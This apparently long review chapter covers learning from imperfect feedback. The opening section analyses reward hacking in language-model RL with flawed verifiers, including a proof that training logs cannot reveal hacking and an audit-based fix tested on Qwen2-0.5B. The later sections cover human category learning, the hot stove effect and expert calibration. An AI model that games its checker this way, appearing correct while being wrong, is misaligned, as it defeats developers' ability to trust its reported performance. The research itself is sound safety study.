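A single group can mislead the model, but training uses many groups, and some mistakes average out. Let α be the rate of accepted errors, meaning the share of wrong responses that the checker passes. Let β be the rate of wrong rejections, the share of correct responses that it fails. A correct response then earns 1 − β on average and a wrong one earns α. The difference between them is

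J = (1 − β) − α = 1 − α − β.

Gupta and Joshi (2026) explain in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that only this difference matters because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which cancels any reward that correct and wrong responses have in common. J, which statisticians call Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness.

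J is different from accuracy. If a model is right 5% of the time, a checker that marks every answer wrong is accurate 95% of the time. But its J is 0, and the model can't learn anything from it.

Suppose a checker passes 20% of wrong responses and fails 10% of correct ones, so J is 0.7, and the model is right 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 attempts, the checker passes 90 of the 100 correct responses and 180 of the 900 wrong ones, so two thirds of the rewards go to wrong responses. Training still improves the model, because correct responses have an average advantage of about +1.42 and wrong ones about −0.16. The average for wrong responses is negative because the 720 that fail outweigh the 180 that pass.

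Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how the probability of a wrong response, w, changes during training. In the simplest version of their model, with one kind of correct response and one kind of wrong response, the rate of change is

−η × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)²,

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. J is the only factor that can be negative, so its sign decides the direction:

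- If J is above zero, wrong responses become rarer and accuracy approaches 100%.
- If J is zero, as when a checker passes 70% of correct and wrong responses alike, accuracy changes only by chance.
- If J is below zero, wrong responses take over. A checker that passes 60% of wrong responses and 50% of correct ones has a J of −0.1, so errors earn more on average than correct answers.

Their coding experiments with artificial checker errors showed the same change of direction around zero.

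When J is positive, the theory implies that the checker's mistakes slow learning but don't change where the model ends up. Halving J roughly doubles the number of updates needed, so developers must be able to run the extra training to get the same result. With a KL penalty, the policy settles short of perfect accuracy, at the point where the pull towards the reference model balances the pull of the rewards. Rad and colleagues show that the policy stays closer to the reference when J is small.

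A model can also learn at different speeds from two checkers with the same J. Take a strict checker that passes 30% of correct responses and no wrong ones, and a lenient one that passes every correct response and 70% of wrong ones. Both have a J of 0.3. For a model that is right 10% of the time, the formula predicts learning about 2.6 times as fast with the strict checker, because its rewards vary less and σ is smaller. However, the formula assumes large groups. With groups of eight, the strict checker would fail every response in 78% of groups, which removes most of this advantage. Late in training, the lenient checker is better, because ten times as much training cuts the remaining errors about a hundredfold with the lenient checker but only tenfold with the strict one.

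### Mistakes that follow a pattern

All of this assumes that the checker's mistakes are random, so that whether a particular wrong response passes depends only on chance. Many real checkers make the same mistakes consistently. For example, if a checker runs three fixed tests, a program that only stores the answers to those tests will pass every time.

Suppose that the earlier checker, with a J of 0.7, passes a wrong response if and only if it contains a certain phrase, and that 20% of wrong responses do at first. Wrong responses with the phrase always earn a reward of 1, while correct responses earn 0.9 on average. As the policy learns to use the phrase, the checker passes a growing share of its wrong responses. If all of them eventually contain the phrase, α rises from 0.2 to 1 and J falls from 0.7 to −0.1, although the checker has not changed.

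Measuring J before training can therefore make a checker look more reliable than it will be during training. Gupta and Joshi note that researchers have measured almost all published error rates on fixed collections of responses, whereas a policy's responses change during training. They also stress that a patterned mistake is exploitable only if the policy produces the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

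### How reward can rise while correctness falls

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse a fixed checker that makes mistakes of this kind. They divide the policy's responses into correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses. They assume that the checker never rejects a correct response, so any loss of correctness must come from the accepted errors.

Let p be the probability that the checker accepts a response, and q the share of accepted responses that are errors. The probability of a correct response is then p(1 − q). The average reward is p, so two policies can have the same reward and very different values of q. The analysis models training as a smooth movement of the weights in the direction that raises p fastest. Reward can therefore never fall, but q can rise or fall.

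A rise in acceptance adds correct responses, while a rise in the error share removes them. Correctness falls when

p × (growth of q) > (1 − q) × (growth of p).

Suppose the checker accepts 60% of responses and 30% of those are errors, so 42% of all responses are correct. If acceptance rises by one percentage point, the share of correct responses rises by about 0.7 points. If the error rate among accepted responses also rises by two points, the share of correct responses falls by about 1.2 points. The net result is reward hacking, because the average reward rises to 61% while the share of correct responses falls to about 41.5%.

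Whether the error share grows depends on how the three groups are related inside the model, since an update on one response also affects others. Let c, e and r be the directions in which the weights must move to raise the log-probabilities of correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses most quickly. Moya and colleagues show that the logarithm of the ratio of accepted errors to correct responses grows at the rate

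p(1 − p) × [(e − c)·(c − r) + q|e − c|²].

The dot stands for a product that is positive when two directions broadly agree and negative when they oppose each other.

The term q|e − c|², called hack bias, is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to their share of the rewarded responses, so the update favours them more as they become more common. If hack bias raises the error share, the next update can favour errors even more.

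Leakage is the term (e − c)·(c − r), which can be positive or negative. It is positive if, in a coding task, rejected programs tend to be long, correct ones shorter, and accepted errors shortest of all because they only store the test answers. An update that moves the policy from rejected programs towards correct ones then makes its programs shorter, which favours accepted errors even more than correct programs. If correct programs are instead the longest and rejected ones the shortest, the same kind of update favours correct programs over accepted errors, so leakage is negative and can outweigh hack bias.

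The simplest case has one correct response, one accepted error and one rejected response, each with its own adjustable score. In this case, accepted errors gain on correct responses whenever they are already more common. If 20% of responses are correct, 30% are accepted errors and 50% are rejected, both accepted groups can still grow by replacing rejected responses. If the figures are 30%, 65% and 5%, few rejected responses are left to replace, and accepted errors grow partly by replacing correct responses.

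Moya and colleagues found a similar progression in a small simulated problem with eight prompts and 48 possible responses to each. In every run, the checker initially accepted two thirds of responses. When 10% of the accepted responses were wrong at the start, reward and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

The outcome depended on more than the starting share of errors. The researchers kept that share at 30% and changed only the characteristics of the rejected responses, which changes leakage. Correctness began to fall almost at once in one version, fell later in another, and kept rising in a third. Developers who look only at accepted responses would therefore miss part of what determines whether hacking grows.

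### What the training record cannot show

Moya and colleagues prove that closely inspecting a training run can't be guaranteed to reveal reward hacking if the checker is the only source of information about correctness. This holds even if the developer has a record of every prompt, response, verdict, weight and update.

The proof compares two possible cases of a training run. In one, every response that the checker accepts is correct. In the other, some accepted responses are wrong, perhaps because a program fails on an input that nobody tested. Both cases start with the same model and the same random choices, so the first responses are the same. The checker's verdicts are also the same, because they depend on its tests and not on whether a response is actually correct. The model therefore receives the same updates and produces the same next responses, and so on until training ends.

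The two records are identical, so a monitor that reads only the record must respond the same way to both. It will either raise a false alarm when every accepted response is correct or stay silent when some are wrong. More training data from the same checker can't help, because the records stay identical however long they get. The problem resembles a hopeless game in partial monitoring.

A monitor that knows some accepted responses are errors still can't tell which ones. If we divide the accepted responses into correct ones and errors in any way, then swap the two labels, the record is again the same. Whatever the monitor concludes about a particular response is therefore right under one labeling and wrong under the other. So for any accepted response, the monitor is wrong at least half the time under one of the two labelings.

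The same swap rules out reducing errors without identifying them. Any change to the training that makes errors less likely under one version makes correct responses less likely under the other. A KL penalty, for example, limits how far the policy can move from the reference model, but it cannot guarantee that errors will fall while correct responses are preserved. Developers also cannot calculate J from the record, because α and β both depend on which responses are truly correct.

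These worst-case results rule out a guarantee that covers every possible truth, but some truths are far less plausible than others. A programmer who sees a Fibonacci function with three stored answers and no calculation knows that it is wrong. That judgement depends on knowing what the task requires, and the checker's verdicts don't contain that knowledge. The theorems therefore don't rule out monitors that use such knowledge, but they don't show how reliable those monitors are.

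### Auditing some of the accepted responses

An audit determines whether a particular response the checker accepted is correct, which the checker's records can't show. If two different accounts of which responses are correct would produce the same records, a single audit can rule one out. Using the result in training is difficult because lowering the probability of a known error can also lower the probability of correct responses.

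Moya and colleagues propose a correction to training. They estimate which change to the weights would make accepted errors more probable, then adjust the weights in the opposite direction, leaving out any part of the adjustment that would change how fast acceptance grows. Since acceptance grows at the same rate and every accepted response is either correct or an error, each percentage point the correction takes from accepted errors goes to correct responses.

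Suppose that an ordinary update would raise accepted errors by 0.8 points and correct responses by 0.2 points. With a one-point correction, accepted errors would instead fall by 0.2 points and correct responses would rise by 1.2 points. Total acceptance rises by one point in both cases. A half-point correction would only slow the growth in errors, so the correction has to be strong enough to overcome the pressure from the checker's rewards.

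Developers can audit a random sample of the accepted responses instead of all of them. If they audit a quarter, they can count each error they find four times, much as Exp3.G scales up the losses it seldom observes. The estimate gets noisier as audits get rarer. The guarantee no longer holds if some kinds of response have no chance of being audited or if the auditors make systematic mistakes.

### A test with a language model

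Moya and colleagues tested the correction on Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion weights. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a given table and write out the resulting 12 digits. The checker verified only the last two. Each prompt also contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose first ten contained at least one error, so copying the hint always produced a wrong answer that the checker accepted.

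The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO, with 320 responses in total, and repeated this five times for each condition. The table gives the average results on test prompts.

| Condition | Accepted | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO without audits | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
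| A quarter of accepted responses audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Half audited | 99.1% | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| All audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |

Without audits, the model had almost stopped solving the task by the end, while its reward was nearly perfect. The J formula would not have predicted this. Before GRPO, the checker passed every correct response and about 56% of wrong ones, so J was about 0.44. That would have been high enough for learning if the checker's mistakes had been random, but it passed the copied hints every time.

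The results with partial auditing are the most useful, because auditing every accepted response amounts to having a perfect checker, and developers who had one could reward correctness directly. Auditing a quarter of accepted responses took an average of 72 audits per run instead of about 293, and the model still got 95.2% correct. The lower accuracy with half audited is probably due to chance, since results varied by several points between runs.

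The experiment gives clearer evidence for the value of audits than for the step that protects acceptance. With full auditing, a simpler correction without that step ended at 98.4% correct, slightly above the full method's 97.2% in the table. However, the full method learned faster, reaching 85% on a separate set of prompts after five rounds, compared with 66% for the simpler one.

The setting also made a clear result easier to get. The model was tiny by current standards and the task was artificial. The researchers had shown the model how to copy the hint before GRPO began, so it didn't have to discover the exploit. The checker stayed the same throughout and never rejected a correct answer. If it had, the policy might also have abandoned correct responses, and total correctness could have fallen even as accepted errors became rarer. A short program could compute all 12 digits, so every audit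 was quick and exact. Auditing medical advice or a long piece of software would require an expert, who could be wrong.

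## Laboratory experiments on people with delayed or missing feedback

When feedback arrives late, people have to remember what they did, whereas a learning algorithm still has an exact record even if all its feedback arrives 99 rounds late. In some tasks, a delay of a few seconds is too long for people to learn well. Most of the laboratory evidence comes from category learning, in which people sort hundreds of pictures into two groups by trial and error.

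### Delay and the learning of categories

Some categories follow a rule that people can put into words, such as "large rectangles belong in A". Others depend on a balance of features that is hard to describe, and psychologists call sorting items into these an information-integration task. For example, an experimenter might show rectangles filled with dots, score each one from 0 to 100 for size and for density, and put it in A if its density score is higher. Participants never see the scores, and the rule "denser than it is large" doesn't help them because size and density have no common unit. With prompt feedback, most people still become fairly good at sorting the rectangles.

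*Delayed feedback effects on rule-based and information-integration category learning* (Maddox, Ashby and Bohil, 2003) compared immediate feedback with delays of 2.5, 5 and 10 seconds. The delay made no difference to people learning a verbal rule, but it lowered accuracy on the information-integration task. The researchers fitted models to people's answers and attributed the drop to people turning to simple rules that didn't suit the categories.

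Smith and colleagues (2014) went further in *Deferred Feedback Sharply Dissociates Implicit and Explicit Category Learning* by withholding feedback until participants had finished a block of pictures. Participants then got feedback on all their successes together and all their failures together. They learned a one-feature rule as well as they did with immediate feedback, but they no longer learned categories that required combining features.

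Both results fit a theory called COVIS (Competition between Verbal and Implicit Systems), which holds that people learn categories in two ways. A verbal system makes up rules and tests them. It keeps the current rule and recent answers in working memory, so it can still learn when feedback is delayed. A procedural system links similar-looking items to a response without using words. It depends on cells in the tail of the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain. When an answer turns out to be right, a release of dopamine strengthens the connections that are still active. They stay active for only a few seconds, so later feedback can't strengthen them.

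Dunn, Newell and Kalish (2012) found in *The Effect of Feedback Delay and Feedback Type on Perceptual Category Learning* that the effect of delay also depends on what people see while they wait. Experimenters often fill the delay with a mask, a picture that carries no information. Delay harmed integration learning when the mask resembled the pictures people were sorting, but not when it was a fixed, less similar pattern. The harm also shrank when the feedback named the correct category instead of only marking the answer right or wrong. Interference from similar pictures seems to explain these results better than a trace in the brain that simply fades with time, since that fading should not depend on the mask.

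Dunn and colleagues also warn that delay harming one task more than another doesn't prove there are two learning systems. A single learning process could produce the same pattern if the two tasks respond to it at different rates. They therefore applied a stricter statistical test. The experiment with the similar mask passed it, which suggests that more than one process was at work there.

### The difficulty objection

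Le Pelley, Newell and Nosofsky (2019), in *Deferred Feedback Does not Dissociate Implicit and Explicit Category-Learning Systems*, offered a simpler explanation. The integration task requires attention to two features, while the rule that Smith and colleagues used requires only one. People have more to remember when two features matter, so deferral may hurt integration learning simply because the task is harder. To separate the explanations, they added a rule that people can put into words but uses two features: short, upright lines belong in A and all other lines in B. Deferral harmed learning of this rule about as much as it harmed integration learning, whereas COVIS predicts that deferral should spare the rule.

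However, Smith and colleagues had used rectangles of dots, while Le Pelley and colleagues had used lines that varied in length and angle. *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning* (Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments that tested whether this difference in pictures mattered. Each participant sorted 600 pictures. With immediate feedback, a high tone followed each correct answer and a low tone each mistake. With deferred feedback, participants sorted six pictures in silence, then heard the high tones for all their correct answers, followed by the low tones for all their mistakes.

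This procedure delays feedback and also hides which answers were wrong. After four high tones and two low ones, the participant knows that two of the six answers were wrong, but any of 15 pairs could be the wrong ones. A total is enough for a person testing the rule "large rectangles belong in A", because repeated blocks of six high tones confirm the rule. But someone learning each picture separately needs to know which answers to change. Edmunds and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't separate the effect of the delay from the effect of losing feedback on individual answers.

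The table gives the share of correct answers in the last 100 pictures.

| Experiment | Pictures | Categories | Immediate | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dots | One-feature rule | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 1 | Dots | Integration | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| 2a | Lines | Two-feature rule and integration, averaged | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| 2b | Lines | Two-feature rule | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 3a | Dots | Two-feature rule | 0.76 | 0.72 |
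| 3a | Dots | Integration | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 3b | Dots | Two-feature rule | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 3b | Dots | Integration | 0.82 | 0.70 |

Experiment 1 repeated the original study and got the same result. Deferring feedback lowered integration learners' accuracy by 11 percentage points. It had almost no effect on learners of the one-feature rule, who were slower during the first 100 pictures but caught up. Given how the researchers generated the pictures, a person who looked only at size could have sorted about 77% of the integration pictures correctly, so the deferred integration group did worse than if they had used a good one-feature rule. The averages also understate the harm because they leave out people who scored below 60% at the end. That excluded eight of the 24 people in the deferred integration group, compared with two of the 20 who had immediate feedback.

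Experiments 2a and 2b used lines and confirmed the objection. Deferral harmed learning of the two-feature rule, and in Experiment 2a it harmed both kinds of category to a similar degree. If the number of features were the whole explanation, the same should have happened with dots. Instead, deferral in Experiment 3a lowered integration learners' scores by 14 points and rule learners' scores by only four, a drop too small to be statistically reliable. Experiment 3b, run at another university, found almost the same result.

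COVIS can explain the results with dots but not those with lines. People can state the two-feature rule in both cases, so the verbal system should cope with deferred feedback in both. The difficulty account instead fails to explain the results with dots. When feedback was immediate, people did worse on the two-feature rule than on the integration task, so the rule was hardly easier, yet deferring feedback harmed performance on it less.

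Each side can try to revise its explanation. Dots are visually complicated, and people may have used one feature when the rule called for two, in which case deferred feedback would have done little harm. But people are also tempted to use one feature in the integration task, where deferred feedback did the most harm. Supporters of COVIS could suppose that people rely on the procedural system only when the categories are hard to describe and the pictures are also complicated, but nobody has yet tested that idea with other complicated pictures. The experiments do show that deferred feedback can harm the learning of complex categories, including some that follow a verbal rule, and that it does little lasting harm to the learning of a simple one.

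People may fall back on simple rules partly because these need so little feedback. Dolguikh, Tracey and Blair (2021), in *The ubiquity of selective attention in the processing of feedback*, describe an experiment by Ashby and colleagues that provided no feedback. Participants tended to sort by a single feature even when the categories depended on two. Those learning a simple rule eventually settled on a good one, but the strategy failed on categories that required integrating both features.

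### When feedback arrives only for some choices

In *Constructivist Coding*, Elwin and colleagues (2007) found no loss of performance after people had learned from selective feedback, even though it gave them a biased sample of outcomes. People had used their general knowledge of the task to reconstruct their experience, rather than only recording the outcomes they had seen.

An employer might reconstruct a missing outcome by noticing that recruits with higher test scores do better work, and concluding that a rejected applicant with a very low score would have done badly. The employer loses nothing if this guess is right, but if it is wrong, they count it with the real evidence as confirmation that the rejection was correct, and no later event will contradict it. Reconstruction can therefore protect people only to the extent that they understand the task correctly.

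How well people learn from partial feedback depends largely on whether they can infer one option's result from another's. In *Implicit Counterfactual Effect in Partial Feedback Reinforcement Learning*, people had to learn by experience which options paid better. Those who saw only the result of their own choice picked the better option 76% of the time, compared with 88% for those who also saw what the other option would have paid. One option's result was little guide to the other's, so these learners had less information than the employer has for inferring the results they didn't see.

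### The hot stove effect

Missing feedback does more harm when a bad experience causes it. Denrell and March (2001) named this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship* retells the Mark Twain story behind the name, in which a cat sits on a hot stove lid once and never sits on one again, even a cold one.

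Suppose a canteen lunch is always worth 5 points to an office worker. A food stall's lunches are equally likely to be worth 10 or 2, so the stall is the better choice, with an average of 6. A worker who judges the stall by its latest lunch will leave after the first bad one. Half of such workers leave after one visit, and about 97% have left after five. They never return, so they never learn that they were mistaken. A worker who overrates the stall keeps eating there and soon finds out. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell describes this asymmetry, in which learners correct overestimates but not underestimates. He proves that it remains even if learners choose the disappointing option less often instead of giving it up.

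The effect makes people look naturally cautious when they may only have learned from a biased sample. The bias is strongest against risky options, because they produce very bad outcomes more often than safe options with the same average. Denrell and March find a similar bias against new options, which may at first seem worse than they are.

Learning more slowly reduces the bias. If the office worker eats ten lunches at the stall before comparing averages, the chance of wrongly rejecting it falls to about 17%. Denrell and March find that imprecise choices and unreliable memory also help, since both bring people back to options they had rejected. But these protections have drawbacks. If the stall really were worse than the canteen, the patient worker would eat many more bad lunches before leaving. Simulations in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse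 bias* likewise show a strong bias when learners give a lot of weight to their latest result, nearly always pick whatever looks best, or both.

Real people explore more than the office worker does. In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) induced a false belief and tested whether people would correct it. Participants chose between two bags with the same mix of coloured balls, three of one colour for every one of the other. First, the computer showed them 12 draws from one bag and four from the other. Participants tended to link the bag they had seen more often with the colour they had seen more often, and they estimated the difference between the bags at about 10 percentage points when it was zero. They then made 84 free draws.

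In the first experiment, one colour earned points and the other earned nothing. The false belief had largely disappeared by the end, whether rewards were common or rare. In the second experiment, one colour took away points and the other had no effect. People corrected the belief when three draws in four brought a loss, but when only one in four did, they still estimated a difference of about 7 points. A person who expects one bag to avoid losses, and finds that it mostly does, has little reason to try the other.

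The contrast between gains and losses is weaker than the significance tests alone suggest. With frequent rewards, the estimated difference fell from 10 points to 4, and with infrequent losses it fell from about 9 to 7. Only the 7-point difference was statistically distinguishable from zero, but it is just 3 points larger than the other. An earlier study by Harris and colleagues, which used gains and losses together, found that the false belief persisted when good outcomes were frequent.

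People can also miss an improvement when they see the results of every option. In *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, options became better or worse over time. With feedback only on the chosen option, people later made the best choice 44% of the time if an option had been improving and 67% if it had been getting worse. Feedback on both options narrowed this gap from 23 percentage points to 12. The hot stove effect can't account for the remaining gap, because these people also saw the results of the option they didn't choose.

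These experiments suggest that selective feedback does little damage when cases resemble one another and people understand the task well enough to infer the feedback they did not see. They also suggest that the hot stove effect occurs when a learner can judge an option only by trying it and stops trying it after bad results.

### Whether people know when feedback is worth having

People who notice that evidence is missing could look for it, but they would need to know when feedback is useful. *Unable to Tell Kind from Wicked Environments* (2018) reports four experiments in which people were insensitive to the value of outcome feedback. People are therefore likely to consult feedback in some situations where it can teach them nothing and go without it in others where it would help.

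People are careful in some respects about how they use feedback. Dolguikh and colleagues analysed eye movements from six category-learning experiments and found that people studied the picture for longer after a mistake. As learning went on, they increasingly skipped the feedback. Skipping it saves time in a laboratory task whose categories never change, but someone who had stopped looking at it would be slow to notice if the categories did change.

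Luck makes feedback harder to judge. In *Learning in a noisy world*, Chen, Jeong and Rigolizzo (2026) showed 412 people the same message asking a seller for a discount, and told some that it had worked and others that it had failed. People who were told it had worked rated how much it taught them about negotiating at 3.46 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.71 among those told it had failed. They were also more certain that they knew the reason for the result. In a separate survey of 200 people, 45% thought that good strategies fail through bad luck more often than bad strategies succeed through good luck, while 36% thought the opposite. Chen and colleagues therefore expect a lucky success to mislead learners more than an unlucky failure. However, these were pilot studies of what people believe, and the experiments on learning itself are still to come.

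### More and faster feedback

Kluger and DeNisi (1996) collected 607 comparisons between people who received feedback on their performance and people who did not for *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance*, a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies). On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the middle of a group to about the 66th percentile. But in more than a third of the comparisons, feedback made performance worse. Kluger and DeNisi argue that feedback helps less when it draws attention away from the task and towards the self, as praise and threats to self-esteem can do.

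*The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) found a similar average effect, 0.48, across 435 studies in education. The effects again varied widely, and feedback with more information about the task worked better than simple reward or punishment.

Several experiments show why the content of feedback matters for performance. In *Effects of different feedback types on information integration in repeated monetary gambles*, people chose better when feedback told them whether they had picked the gamble with the higher average payoff. Seeing what the gamble paid helped less, since a good gamble can lose. *When feedback is ignored* (Jacoby, Mazursky and colleagues, 1984) distinguishes outcome feedback from cognitive feedback, which explains why an answer was accurate or inaccurate. In *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments*, people who managed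 simulated software projects did best with cognitive feedback. In a series of earlier studies, outcome feedback alone had failed to improve performance in tasks of this kind, where conditions keep changing.

Telling people only whether they were right can be enough when the error is simple and they would otherwise never hear of it. Someone who knows that a message is sarcastic tends to overestimate how obvious the sarcasm is to a reader without the background, and in everyday life the reader seldom reports the misunderstanding. *Lifting the curse of knowing* describes an experiment that gave participants this feedback. Their final judgements were much more accurate than those of people who got none, and a plain report of accuracy worked as well as a narrative.

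Casas-Arce, Lourenço and Martínez-Jerez (2016) gave 800 professionals at an insurance repair company feedback on customer satisfaction, varying how detailed it was and whether it came weekly or monthly. More detailed or more frequent feedback did not always improve their work. An ideal reasoner could ignore any report it didn't need, so extra feedback should never harm it.

Delayed feedback can even help people remember what they learned. Butler, Karpicke and Roediger (2007), in *The Effect of Type and Timing of Feedback on Learning From Multiple-Choice Tests*, had students read texts and answer questions about them. On a later test, students remembered more if they had received the correct answers after a delay than if they had received them immediately, probably because the delayed answers served as a second study session and people remember material better when they space out their study.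 Unlike the tones in the deferred groups, this feedback gave the correct answer to each question, so students did not have to work out which response it referred to.

Schmidt and colleagues (1989) found a similar reversal in people learning a timed arm movement, who got their results after every attempt or in summaries of 5, 10 or 15 attempts. Those with the longer summaries did worse during practice but better two days later, when they had to perform without feedback. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that people who get a result after every attempt come to rely on it and learn less about judging the movement for themselves. Corrigan-Halpern and Ohlsson (2002), in *Feedback Effects in the Acquisition of a Hierarchical Skill*, likewise caution that the feedback that works best in training may not be the best for transfer to other situations. Edmunds and colleagues measured accuracy while the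 tones were still sounding, so their experiments don't show how well either group would have sorted the pictures a few days later without the tones.

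## Field studies of professions with good and poor feedback

Laboratory participants may practise for an hour, but professionals practise for years and their mistakes have real consequences. Long experience makes some professionals highly skilled but leaves others little better than beginners. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined this difference in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent much of his career showing where intuition goes wrong, while Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually think of a single plan, imagine carrying it out and go ahead if it seems to work. The two report that they expected to disagree on many issues but found that they mostly agreed.

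### Two conditions for skilled intuition

Kahneman and Klein treat intuition as recognition. The situation reminds the expert of a familiar pattern, which supplies the answer. They argue that these answers are reliably good only if the environment has stable links between cues and later events, and the expert has had the chance to learn those links through long practice with rapid, clear feedback.

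Nurses in neonatal intensive care met both conditions. They could spot infants with life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the cues they were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. An infected infant soon shows obvious symptoms, so a nurse would quickly learn whether a suspicion was right.

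Share traders get prompt, exact feedback every day, but their environment fails the first condition, that it be predictable. If public information could show that a share was about to rise, the price would already have risen. Long-range political forecasting fails the same condition. Philip Tetlock's study found expert forecasters no better at it than untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible. An environment can involve luck and still be predictable in their sense, as in poker, where good players do better over time than bad ones.

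In 1992, the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed the evidence on experts in many occupations. Kahneman and Klein summarise the results:

| Performance of experienced people | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
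| Good at some tasks and poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

Shanteau linked good performance to predictable outcomes, ample experience, good feedback, and material that does not change while the expert examines it. These advantages tend to occur together, so the table can't show how much of the difference in performance is due to feedback. A grain inspector judges a sample that doesn't change and that a colleague can re-examine. A personnel selector predicts how a person will behave over several years, which is hard to do and takes a long time to check.

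Kahneman and Klein think most professionals belong in the last row. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging accounts receivable (money that customers owe) but much worse at judging signs of fraud. An auditor who overlooks a fraud may never learn of the mistake.

### Why confidence is a poor guide

In the 1950s, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. After watching and interviewing each candidate, he felt sure he could predict how that person would do. Statistics from the training school then showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained just as confident about individual candidates. The feedback was accurate, but it described the assessments as a group, while his confidence came from each interview.

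According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on how well the available information fits together, even if the information is poor. Several weak clues that point the same way can make a person very sure. People can't tell by introspection whether an intuition comes from skill or from a mental shortcut. Kahneman and Klein recommend asking instead how predictable the environment is and what chance the person has had to learn it.

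Good feedback on one task can create false confidence in another. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will succeed commercially but unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced. Kahneman and Klein point out that such professionals often get ample feedback on their short-term judgements, while feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous".

### Weather forecasters and physicians

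Researchers can check confidence against results by measuring calibration. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain on certain days is well calibrated at that level if it rains on nine in ten of them, and has overestimated the chance if it rains on only seven in ten. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, cite a 1977 study by Murphy and Winkler in which it rained on 90% of the occasions when meteorologists had given a 90% chance. In research on predictions more generally, people who are 90% confident are typically right about 70% of the time.

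Calibration is only one part of skill. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 1981) describes the opposite problem in physicians treating possible pneumonia patients at an outpatient clinic. The physicians gave more weight to more informative symptoms, but they overestimated the probability of pneumonia.

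AuntMinnie's *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says* describes a later survey that found the same tendency. Practitioners read a clinical scenario and estimated the probability of disease before and after a test. The estimates of attending physicians, the senior group, were closer to the evidence than those of residents or nurse practitioners, but still far too high.

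| Situation | Attending physicians' estimate | Probability according to the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia after a positive X-ray | 95% | 46–65% |
| Pneumonia after a negative X-ray | 50% | 10–19% |
| Breast cancer after a positive mammogram | 50% | 3–9% |

Feedback is the usual explanation for differences between professions, as in Hogarth's contrast between weather forecasters and emergency physicians. A physician who suspects pneumonia and prescribes antibiotics may see the patient recover, but the patient may have had a virus and recovered without them. Larrick and Feiler add that patients who come back are a biased sample, which can distort a physician's view of how well the first treatment worked.

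Rarity is another possible explanation for the difference, but it can't account for all of the errors. Pneumonia is uncommon among people with coughs, so a physician who forgets this will overestimate its likelihood. However, Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead found that their physicians appeared to use information about how common the disease was correctly. In the survey, physicians also overestimated the chance of pneumonia by at least 30 percentage points after a positive X-ray, when the true chance was about even, so rarity can't explain that error. Rarity can still limit learning, because a physician who seldom sees a disease gets few chances to correct a wrong impression of it.

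Physicians may also give high estimates because missing a case is worse than treating a healthy patient. *Bias and asymmetric loss in expert forecasts* (2008) partly supports this. It found that when physicians forecast how long patients would survive, guessing wrong in one direction was worse for them than in the other, and their forecasts reflected this. But their underlying beliefs were poorly calibrated too. A cautious physician also doesn't need to exaggerate the probability, and can instead decide to treat when it is only 20%. In *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment*, Christensen-Szalanski and colleagues found that most physicians did seem to act on such a threshold, though it varied widely between them. And the survey used written scenarios, so missing the disease would have harmed nobody.

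Practice in stating probabilities is harder to rule out. Meteorologists publish percentages every day, while a physician usually records a diagnosis and may use "80%" to mean little more than "probably". The summary of a 1981 review, reposted by Daily Speculations as *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023), describes weather forecasters as "quite well calibrated" and notes their years of experience in assessing probabilities. Such practice seems to help mainly with the practised task. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) trained people to state better probabilities and found that the benefit carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

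Practice is also hard to separate from feedback, since a forecaster who never learned whether it rained would have nothing to adjust to. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that people who know the outcomes of all earlier events should always expect their probabilities to be well calibrated. Without that knowledge, they should expect good calibration on a set of similar events only if they regard those events as independent. This result describes what a consistent person should expect, but real people may fail to learn from the outcomes they see.

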